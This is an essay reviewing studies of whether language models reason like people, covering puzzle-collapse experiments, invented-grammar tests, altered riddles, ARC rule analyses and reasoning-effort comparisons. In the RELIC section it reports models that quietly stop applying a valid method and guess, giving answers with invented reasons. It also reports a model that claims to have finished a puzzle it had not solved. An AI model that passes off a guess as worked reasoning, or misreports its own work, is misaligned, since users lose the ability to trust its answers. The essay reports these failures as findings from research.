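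The researchers also counted the tokens in the chains of thought. The number grew with the size of the puzzle at first, but it started to fall near the point of collapse, although the models still had plenty of tokens left. The fall was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest for Claude. If reasoning is a search that lasts as long as the problem requires, a harder puzzle should lead to a longer search, so this fall is stronger evidence against reasoning than the wrong answers are.

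The content of Claude's chains of thought also changed with puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, it often wrote a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tended to reach the correct solution late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it often stuck with an early wrong attempt and never found a correct solution.

Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models the algorithm. In the Tower of Hanoi, to move $n$ disks, you move the top $n - 1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the $n - 1$ disks on top of it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them, and that they had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

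They report the same result for Checker Jumping, but that test is weaker evidence because the instructions they gave amount to trying each possible move and backtracking when stuck. A model that followed those instructions would still have had to search for the solution.

### Did the models run out of room?

Alex Lawsen replied within days in a comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He argued that the failures in the experiment reflected practical limits rather than poor reasoning.

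One such limit is the length of the answer. Lawsen estimates that writing down a move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

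That would explain a list that ends too soon, but not one that contains illegal moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but a model that gave this answer would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, so the correction doesn't change their main result.

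Finally, Lawsen objected to scoring models on full lists of moves. He asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly argue for letting models use tools. They describe a model that answered that a puzzle was impossible, then solved it once it had tools.

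Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare their test to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student can do without software. This is a fair reply for the Tower of Hanoi, whose program appears in many textbooks. A model that writes the program has the algorithm in some form, but it may have recalled the text without being able to carry out the steps. The program is enough for a user who wants the puzzle solved, but it doesn't show whether the model can follow a rule for 255 steps.

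### Slips or a missing algorithm?

A solver can know the right algorithm and still fail on a long puzzle. Ten disks take $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ moves. Suppose that a solver has the right algorithm and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and that mistakes are independent and never corrected. The chance of finishing without an error is

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
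|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | practically 0 |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. A solver that made 99.33% of its moves correctly would also solve eight disks about 18% of the time, but nine disks only about 3% of the time. It could easily fail all of 25 attempts at nine disks. The drop from eight to nine therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 lacked the algorithm.

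Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out slips by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. DeepSeek-R1 still failed, and did slightly worse. But this rules out only slips caused by random choice. A model may also assign the highest probability to a wrong move in some positions, and it will then make that mistake even at temperature zero.

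Other results are harder to explain by a constant error rate. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. If it had applied the same algorithm with the same reliability, the first error should have come at about the same place on average. Claude also solved five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, often by the fourth of 11 crossings. A solver that knew the method and made 99% of its moves correctly would complete all 11 crossings about 90% of the time.

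Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few examples. This would fit approximate retrieval. Lawsen explains such contrasts differently, in a comparison with Blocks World. He argues that a simple rule determines the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while other puzzles require a choice between several moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that River Crossing with only three pairs offers few possibilities to search. Neither side measured how often the puzzles appear in training text, so the experiment can't decide between the two explanations.

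Better tests could distinguish a model that has the algorithm but sometimes slips from one that has learned what solutions usually look like. In the first case, separate attempts should go wrong in different places, and taking the most common choice at each move should repair most of the errors. Showing the model the current position after every move should also help, and starting from an unusual arrangement of disks shouldn't matter much, as long as the algorithm covers it. In the second case, attempts should tend to fail in the same places, and the model should do much worse from an unusual start. Such tests work best on puzzles small enough that the output limit can't explain the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retests the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks, a size at which Shojaee and colleagues had already reported an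 almost complete collapse.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model, without a long chain of thought. The model made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. Move 23 should have been disk 1, because the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn in the shortest solution. The model continued with illegal moves until move 63, then ended with a claim that it had finished. The shortest solution takes 63 moves for six disks but 127 for seven. This looks more like a partly memorized solution than a mistake in applying the rule, although it is only one attempt by a weak model.

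### Have newer models got past this?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a peculiarity in the training of models that have since been replaced, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue". He said it would be interesting to revisit the results, but cited no new run of the puzzles.

His statement is plausible because the models in Apple's experiment date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer models have produced long, valid proofs, which requires far greater reliability at each step. But writing a proof is different from listing a thousand near-identical moves, and we can't know how the newer models do on the puzzles without rerunning the experiment.

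Kambhampati says that Apple's researchers exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow given its training. He accepts that later models seem to have extended this limit, though unevenly. On this view, a 2026 model might solve the puzzle with 12 disks and fail with 16.

That pattern alone wouldn't prove him right, because a very reliable solver with the right algorithm would produce it too. At 99.99% accuracy per move, such a solver would succeed with 12 disks about two times in three. With 16 disks, which take 65,535 moves, it would succeed only about once in 700 attempts. A useful rerun would therefore report how often the models succeed, where their first errors occur, and how many tokens they use.

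### When models start to guess

Another experiment avoids most of the objections to Apple's puzzles. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models an invented grammar and a string of made-up words, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. The grammar is a list of replacement rules. For example, one rule might replace S with A followed by B, another might replace A with C followed by D, and another might replace C with the word "t43". The grammar can produce a string if you can get to it from S by applying the rules.

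Each answer is "yes" or "no", so a model can't fail because the answer is too long to write out. Every question has a correct answer, and since a program generates the grammars at random, the models almost certainly haven't seen them. Petty and colleagues made 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each type, and strings of up to 50 words. They tested eight models, mostly in the spring of 2025.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 70.4%, and its smaller reasoning model o4-mini scored 59.2%. Random guessing would give 50%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to near chance on the larger grammars.

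When the task was easy, models could often use a valid method. GPT-4.1-mini split a five-word string at every possible place, checked which rules could produce each part, and found a full derivation. On harder tasks, models often relied on features that don't prove whether the grammar can produce a string, such as its length. One model rejected a string because it lacked a certain word, but that word wasn't in the grammar either. The rejection was correct, so it would have been scored as a success despite the faulty reasoning.

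To measure this shift, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the chains of thought of the three GPT-4.1 models into those that tried to apply the rules and those that guessed, and checked its judgments against those of people. The share that applied the rules peaked on very short strings and then fell quickly. Token use peaked at about the same point, at roughly a tenth of the limit, and then declined. It should have kept rising, because the work in the standard method grows as

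$$G \cdot \ell^3$$

where $G$ is the number of rules and $\ell$ the length of the string, so a string twice as long can take eight times the work.

OpenAI doesn't reveal the chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed the same curve. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also began to guess. They call this "quiet quitting" because a user who sees only the answer wouldn't notice.

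Guessing isn't always a failure of reasoning. With 500 rules and 50 words, the formula gives over 60 million steps, far more than any of these models could write, and Petty and colleagues expected performance to reach chance at some size. But accuracy fell most sharply between 5 and 15 words, depending on the model, when the models still had most of their tokens left. The experiment is good evidence that these models had a valid procedure and stopped using it as the task grew. It is weaker evidence that continuing would have led them to correct answers, since some also made mistakes while following the right method.

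Tal Linzen, who worked on RELIC, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". RELIC shows whether these models can do so in general, without settling how to define reasoning.

### Failures on short problems

Problems can get harder for models without getting longer. *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard experiment that varied how many relationships a solver has to consider at once. Some of the tasks were number versions of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which you find the missing entry in a grid. Accuracy dropped sharply as the number of relationships rose, even though the problems were short and well within the models' memory limits. This result is hard to explain only by slips over many written steps.

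*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys hundreds of studies and sorts the failures into three kinds. Fundamental failures come from how models work and appear in many tasks. Others are limited to one area, such as judging what another person believes. The rest are failures of robustness, where a model does well until someone makes a minor change to the problem.

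Changing a problem can make AI models fail at counting, arithmetic, and questions about social life and the physical world. Old information can interfere with new information much more in models than in people, as if someone told that a meeting had moved from three o'clock to four, and then to five, kept turning up at three. Rewording a moral question or asking it in another language can change a model's judgment. GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether it could tell what a character in a story wrongly believes. GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard versions, but simple changes can still make them fail.

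People share some of these failures. Song and colleagues report that models give too much weight to the first number they see, respond to how a question frames the facts, and struggle more with unfamiliar content. Other failures involve abilities that people usually have. The survey shows what can go wrong but not how often it does today, because it collects published failures, many from models that companies have since replaced.

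### Riddles with the trick removed

Song and colleagues find that models are weak at inhibition, among other things. Inhibition means holding back a habitual response when the situation calls for a different one. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by giving models and people the same questions.

Researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solver has to explain how this is possible, and the answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

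Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. The researchers also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University. Each adult answered three riddles and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. Unexpected answers counted as correct if they made logical sense.

| | Riddles | Altered riddles | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
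| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The models and the people had nearly the same overall score but tended to make opposite mistakes. On altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from treating the riddle as a trick question, while 57.6% of people's errors on real riddles came from taking the riddle literally.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each and asking them to continue. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A model that had memorised a riddle was more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve the altered version. This is the study's most direct evidence that memory was producing the answers.

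The study doesn't show that reasoning models have this weakness, because none of the models used a long chain of thought. The instructions asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even under these conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% overall and usually noticed that the trick was gone, so language models don't inevitably fail this way. The human and model scores are also not quite comparable. People could take as long as they liked, and on the real riddles, the researchers discarded a few answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised.

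It is also odd to ask how someone could arrive on Sunday and leave on Monday, so a reader may reasonably suspect a misprint in a well-known riddle and answer the original. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if this is a sensible guess based on past riddles, the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. Most of the people answered as if they had checked.

### Would people pass these tests?

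Neither Apple's researchers nor Petty and colleagues gave their tasks to people. Someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi and writes down a move every three seconds would need 51 minutes for ten disks, and would probably make a mistake. Without disks to look at, which the models also lacked, she might well make a mistake with only eight. Given 500 grammar rules and a string of 50 words, most people would probably start guessing too.

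We wouldn't conclude that she doesn't know the rule, because she could explain it and could tell us the next move if we showed her the disks at any stage. Her performance on a long list is a poor measure of her competence. Judging a model more harshly for the same failure would be the kind of anthropocentric bias that van Duijn and colleagues describe.

People, like models, may do better on the Tower of Hanoi than on River Crossing. Someone who has learned the rule for moving the disks could finish 31 moves and then get stuck on River Crossing with three actors and three agents, because she has no rule for that puzzle and has to search for a solution.

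But a person who finds a task too long will usually say so or admit to guessing, while some of the models in RELIC gave a plain "yes" or "no" with an invented reason. Judging by the Princeton volunteers, most people also don't do worse on a simple question because they know a similar riddle. Researchers would have to give people the same long puzzles under the same conditions, with written moves, no disks and no chance to check the position, to find out how much of the collapse is unique to models.

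## Do models solve problems by the rules people use?

A model's score on altered problems can show that its method still works, but not what the method is. Researchers can also ask the model about its method by showing it a few examples and having it state the rule behind them and apply that rule to a new case. They then grade the rule and the answer separately.

Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, suit this approach. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure a human-like form of intelligence, so he built the puzzles on notions he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. When an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a test set, he called it "a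 genuine breakthrough".

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* whether models use those notions to get such scores. The group, which includes Melanie Mitchell, chose ConceptARC, an easier set of puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, 480 in all. The group tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, three reasoning models from 2025. In the text version, the models saw each grid as rows of digits, where each digit from 0 to 9 stood for a colour. The human results came from an earlier study in which online participants saw pictures of the grids, built their answers with an editing tool and described the rule they had used.

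The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule "intended" if it used the idea the designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples. Sorting takes some judgment, but when four people independently sorted 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on an average of about 85% of the rules.

### The colour in the middle

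One puzzle turns a row of colours into a single cell. A human participant wrote that you select the colour in the middle, and o3 gave the same rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, put them in ascending order and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Three invented rows show how the two rules compare:

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
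|---|---|---|
| 4 4 7 4 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 2 8 | 2 | 5 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows couldn't tell the rules apart. In the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer to the test, so it counted as a success. But the rule depends on which digit stands for which colour, and the designers meant the digits to be arbitrary.

Claude did better on a puzzle in which the top and bottom objects disappear, stating the intended rule. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every example. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, used the colour digits to break ties, and removed the first two. No model consistently used one kind of rule. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the cases, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of them.

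Some unintended rules are hard to expose. In a puzzle about shapes stacked on top of one another, Claude identified the bottom shape as the least dense one, measuring density as the number of cells in a shape divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This rule would also have solved the puzzle's other test grids, but it would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape wasn't the least dense.

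### Right answers from other rules

At medium reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model writes before answering, o3 got 77.1% of the text cases right, compared with 73% for people. Beger and colleagues compared the rules of all three models using a version in which the models could also run Python programs, which made little difference to o3's score. The last column below is calculated from the percentages they published for correct and incorrect grids.

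| | Correct grids | Share of these with an unintended or incorrect rule | Cases with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 57% |
| People | 73% | 7.3% | at least 54% |

More than a quarter of o3's correct answers came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples. Without Python, the share was nearly a third. Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3, although its accuracy was about 20 points lower. Roughly half of o3's lead came from carrying out intended rules more reliably, and the rest came from other rules that happened to give the right answer.

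Unintended rules often didn't work, though. Based on the same percentages, o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures for Gemini are nearly the same. So the unintended rules differed from people's and were less general, even though they fit every example the model had seen.

The group also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depends on the digits by replacing each one with a symbol, such as "?" for 1, in Chollet's original puzzles. Accuracy over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%, so the model still solved most of the puzzles. A solver that treated the digits only as labels shouldn't be affected. The drop therefore suggests that training on the usual format had helped the model, though rows of punctuation may also be harder for it to process.

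### Right rules, wrong grids

The models' accuracy fell sharply when they were given the puzzles as pictures instead of digits. Even with Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%.

The models' rules were correct more often than their answers. The intended rule appeared in 40.0% of o3's responses, 14.4% of Claude's and 23.5% of Gemini's. When Gemini gave the intended rule, its grid was still wrong about four times in five. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place or mixed up colours. The researchers found such visual errors in about half of o3's responses and over three quarters of Gemini's.

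Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against assuming that a model that fails a task always lacks the ability being tested. They call this mistake "auxiliary oversight", because the failure may come from an auxiliary factor outside that ability. For example, a student who can't solve a problem in her head may solve it with pen and paper. Here, the ability is finding an abstract rule, and the auxiliary factor is reading a picture accurately. Misreading pictures explains only some of the failures, since the models still missed the intended rule in most of the picture cases.

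### How good is the comparison with people?

Gaps in the human data could substantially change the comparison with models. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, and the earlier study collected no rules for wrong answers. If all the unclassified rules were shortcuts, the human share of unintended or incorrect rules would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, because 91% of the rules that the researchers could classify were intended ones.

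People also saw pictures, while the models in the table saw digits. People given rows of digits might start to notice which digits were larger. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on this same text format as evidence of human-like abstraction, and that their results show this inference is unsafe. Their reply is sound because it depends only on the models' results, but it doesn't establish that people would use fewer shortcuts under the same conditions.

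A model may also state one rule and use another. The researchers found that the grids followed from the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined, and in 98% of o3's text responses. This check is weak when the answer is right, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. Wrong answers are more informative. In about half of o3's wrong answers on text, the stated rule was an unintended one that fitted all the examples. If o3 had applied the intended rule instead, most of those grids should have been right.

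In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to Chollet's puzzles from people and reasoning models, rather than the rules they stated. For each puzzle, the researchers started with a program that solves it correctly. A language model suggested small edits, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that the person or model had given. They found such a program for about half of the people's wrong answers and about half of the models'.

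The resulting programs show that both people and models tended to adopt rules that were too simple, fitted only some of the examples, or depended on the wrong feature. For instance, one participant's answer matched a program that picks the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that works for the first two examples but not the third. These similar errors don't show that people and models used the same procedures, since several programs often produce the same wrong grid. The method also looks only for rules close to the correct one, so it could easily miss a strange rule about digits.

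The models in the ConceptARC study are now old, and its puzzles had been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each, and gave them to newer models that anyone can download. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right on average, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

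This could mean that the models often used rules that work on some grids and not on others. But suppose a model knew the right rule for 70% of the puzzles and made no mistake on 90% of their grids. It would average 63%, and its chance of solving all ten grids of a puzzle would be

$$0.7 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.24$$

Ordinary slips could therefore also explain the result. The researchers didn't ask for rules or test people on the new puzzles, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

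### Which objects are "wudsy"?

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reports an experiment at Brown University that found a closer match with people. The solver has to learn what a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" means. It sees a few objects of various sizes, colours and shapes, says which of them are wudsy, learns the right answers and moves on to the next set. Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 needed only "and", "or" and "not", as in "circle or blue". The rest depended on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object". The human results came from an earlier experiment.

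On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% correctly under the simpler rules, and people labelled 93.2% correctly. Under the other rules, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and people scored 79.2%. When the researchers also asked GPT-4 for its rule, its labels under the simpler rules agreed with the rule it stated 96.3% of the time. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1% of the simpler rules and none of the others. When the true rule was "the only blue object", for example, GPT-4 gave "small blue (rectangle or triangle)", which matched 82% of the labels it had seen.

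So far, the study resembles the one on ConceptARC, in which models also scored well using rules that nobody had intended. GPT-4 tended to string together features of earlier examples. But the Brown researchers could not compare GPT-4's rules with people's, because the participants described their rules much less precisely than they seemed to apply them. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes string features together too.

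The models' answers provide evidence of a closer match. The researchers further trained Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, on people's answers. For each object in new lists, they compared the probability that the model called it wudsy with the share of people who did. The model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers. A copy trained on the correct answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%. The first model must therefore have learned something about people's mistakes as well as the right answers. It also matched people on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of its training, as long as those rules combined familiar elements. It had little success with rules that used a new idea, such as "the colour most of the objects have".

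Roman Feiman, one of the researchers, describes "a behavioral match that you can't ignore" in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*. The match is impressive, but the researchers had trained the model to produce it. Jake Russin, a Brown researcher who didn't take part, raises a related concern about all language models, since they learn from human text. A model may behave like a person because it shares some principle with people, or "merely because the model has learned to imitate humans". The experiment shows that a language model can be trained to make the choices people make, including many of their mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 or o3 finds rules the way people do.

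### One grammar or fourteen answers

More recent models have faced a harder version of the same task. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary-school students work out the grammar of unfamiliar languages from a few words or sentences and their translations. They must also explain the rules they found, and the jury gives points for the explanation. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the five individual problems from that year's contest before the problems were published. Jury members marked selected solutions with the scheme they had used for the students. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth among 255 contestants. The lowest gold-medal score was 70.

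The jurors noticed that students' explanations tended to give one compact analysis covering all the data in a problem, while the models' explanations more often went from one question to the next. In a problem on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash first explained the words for objects as formed by repeating colour words. When a later question asked how the colour words arise, it gave the correct account, in which some of them are formed by repeating words for objects. A student who had found this rule would probably go back and correct her earlier answers.

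The models also missed broad patterns. In Komnzo, another language of the region, none of them identified the element *-a-*, which appears in sentences about the more distant past. Gemini split one verb in the wrong place and invented a sound change to make the pieces fit. This resembles the overcomplicated rules that o3 sometimes gave for grids, although these models are newer and much better at their task.

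But Sánchez and colleagues had split the five problems into 14 tasks and asked the models to explain each one separately, which they acknowledge contributed to the inconsistent explanations. Students write a single explanation for a whole problem, so the jury might have seen more coherent analyses if the models had received the same instructions. The instructions don't explain the missed patterns as well. The jurors also saw similarities, such as starting with word order. They report their impressions without counting how often each difference occurred.

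### Does an unintended rule mean no reasoning?

Millière and Rathkopf object to dismissing a model's ability just because its strategy isn't the human one. They call this "mechanistic chauvinism". A critic might do this by concluding from the puzzle about the middle colour that Claude got the right answer without reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf instead judge a strategy by how general and flexible it is. They argue that a model with a general algorithm for addition can add, unlike a table of stored sums, even if people use a different algorithm.

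Claude's rule also fails this test, because it can give the wrong answer if you assign the digits differently. That reason has nothing to do with people. Similarly, the difference between 96% and 55% in o3's results shows that its unintended rules were, on the whole, less general.

Some unintended rules do better. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini treated an empty region as outside if it connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classed this rule as unintended because it relies on connections between neighbouring cells instead of the idea of one shape containing another. But programmers often use the same method to tell inside from outside, and it works for closed shapes of any form. Gemini's rule has a different weakness, which is that it deletes only cells that touch the outside region, so it would leave the middle of a solid three-by-three block. Anyone can find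 this flaw by trying the rule on a new grid, without knowing how people solve the puzzle.

Whether this is reasoning depends on the definition. A model that finds an odd rule and applies it exactly is reasoning by Lawrence and Maasch's definition. Beger and colleagues don't deny this. They say that unintended rules aren't incorrect, and that non-human strategies can be welcome, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But their conclusion is about human-like abstraction, which ARC was supposed to measure, so differences from people do count against the models for that purpose.

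Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers can start from human abilities when deciding what to look for, but shouldn't require models to work the way people do. If a definition of adding required brain cells, no experiment could show that a computer adds. Their argument answers a possible objection that human thought is the only standard available, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from what people write.

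This is a good reply, but a rule is general only over some range of cases, and somebody has to choose that range. Claude's rule, "take the second smallest", fails if the digits are arbitrary labels. If they were prices, it might be the right rule, and the position in the row might be accidental. The examples in the puzzle don't show which reading is correct. ConceptARC settles this by treating a puzzle as the same when its colours change, because people see it that way.

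## Do models struggle and err where people do?

The rules people and models give for solving problems may not be the ones they use, so researchers can also compare which problems take each of them the most effort and which mistakes they make.

Shared mistakes are a better clue to a shared procedure than shared correct answers, which any good procedure would produce. Suppose two pupils each get 90% of their sums right, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten numbers. If they work separately, both will be right on 81% of the sums, but they will give the same wrong answer on only

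$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.001$$

of them, or one sum in a thousand. A teacher who finds three identical mistakes in a test of 50 sums can be fairly sure that something connects them. The pupils may have copied, or they may both forget to carry. There may also be a misprint in the test, which would mislead two pupils with quite different methods.

### Seconds and tokens

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT, compares the effort of people and models by timing people on seven kinds of problem and counting the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought for the same problems. The researchers didn't time the model because, as MIT News explains, its speed depends more on the hardware than on its effort.

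Two of the tasks were arithmetic, with the sums in digits or in words. The others were syllogisms, questions about whether statements are consistent, problems in which you combine several comparisons, everyday judgments about causes, and Chollet's grid puzzles. Within each task, the measure of agreement is

$$r = \text{Corr}(\log C, \log RT)$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens the model writes for a problem and $RT$ is the average time people take over it. A correlation of 1 would mean that either number perfectly predicts the other, and 0 would mean that neither helps.

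*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57 between people's times and the model's effort within a task, which accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation between the averages for the seven tasks was 0.97. Arithmetic took both people and the model the least effort, and the grid puzzles took the most.

### What seven averages can show

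The correlation of 0.97 is striking, but it comes from only seven points. If the tasks were a random sample of reasoning tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.80 to nearly 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hu and Wang, who left out the grid puzzles and used two open models from OpenAI, got a correlation of about 0.89. With six points, its confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.99.

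The tasks weren't a random sample, either. They range from small sums to puzzles that can take minutes, and almost any measure of effort would put tasks this different in roughly the same order. Even counting the words and symbols in each question might produce a similar order. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states that agreement with a claim is poor evidence if the method had little chance of finding a flaw in the claim. The seven averages could have revealed a model that wrote more about sums than about grids, but they couldn't distinguish a human-like solver from any other solver that writes more when there is more to work out.

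Comparing questions within a task is a harder test, especially after controlling for question length. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) did this with 160 very short stories and 120 people. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that he jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, which is the right answer. The form of such a question doesn't show how hard it is, so a model can't simply have learned that questions of a certain form need long answers.

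Longer stories took people longer. After controlling for length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in people's times. For DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur told to think step by step, it was 0.20, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. These figures come from one attempt per story. When Arthur averaged 25 attempts by one of the models, at a setting that lets it vary its wording, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The match is real but much looser than 0.97 suggests, and it may not be specific to reasoning models.

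### A bird and a car

Three critics replied to de Varda and colleagues in the journal PNAS in 2026, and the researchers answered each of them. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

Vankov and colleagues argued that reasoning models may simply have learned to be wordy. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, wrote a long chain of thought even for 2 + 2. Changing the model's reasoning-effort setting also hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. If the problems required those tokens, the lower settings should have led to more mistakes. De Varda and colleagues replied that chain length is linked to accuracy and rises with several kinds of complexity. The 2 + 2 example does little to weaken their argument, because a model that writes too much about every problem may still write the most about the hardest ones, and a correlation depends only on such differences.

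Yueqing Hu questioned the chains' faithfulness, or how closely they match the process that produced the answer. The text might steer what the model writes next without describing its computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a chain's length can reflect how much thinking a problem takes even if the chain isn't faithful. De Varda had already told MIT News that the chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language. The reply works because the model makes another pass through its network for every token, so the number of tokens measures how much computation it did, regardless of their content.

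Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer over longer journeys, so their travel times would correlate well even though one flaps its wings and the other burns petrol. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match between people and models still needs explaining, and that they were not claiming the two use the same procedure. In terms of Marr's levels, they claim that the two systems are alike in what they compute and in how the demands of a problem determine how much processing it requires.

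This position is reasonable but more modest than the "human-like approach to thinking" that MIT News reported. Accepting it also means giving up the main reason psychologists measure response times, which is to find out about procedures.

### Carrying the one

If a change to a problem slows people but not a model, that would suggest they solve it differently. Hu and Wang looked for such changes in arithmetic. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit ones. On average, people always took longer on the harder version, and the models wrote more tokens for it in 47 of 48 comparisons.

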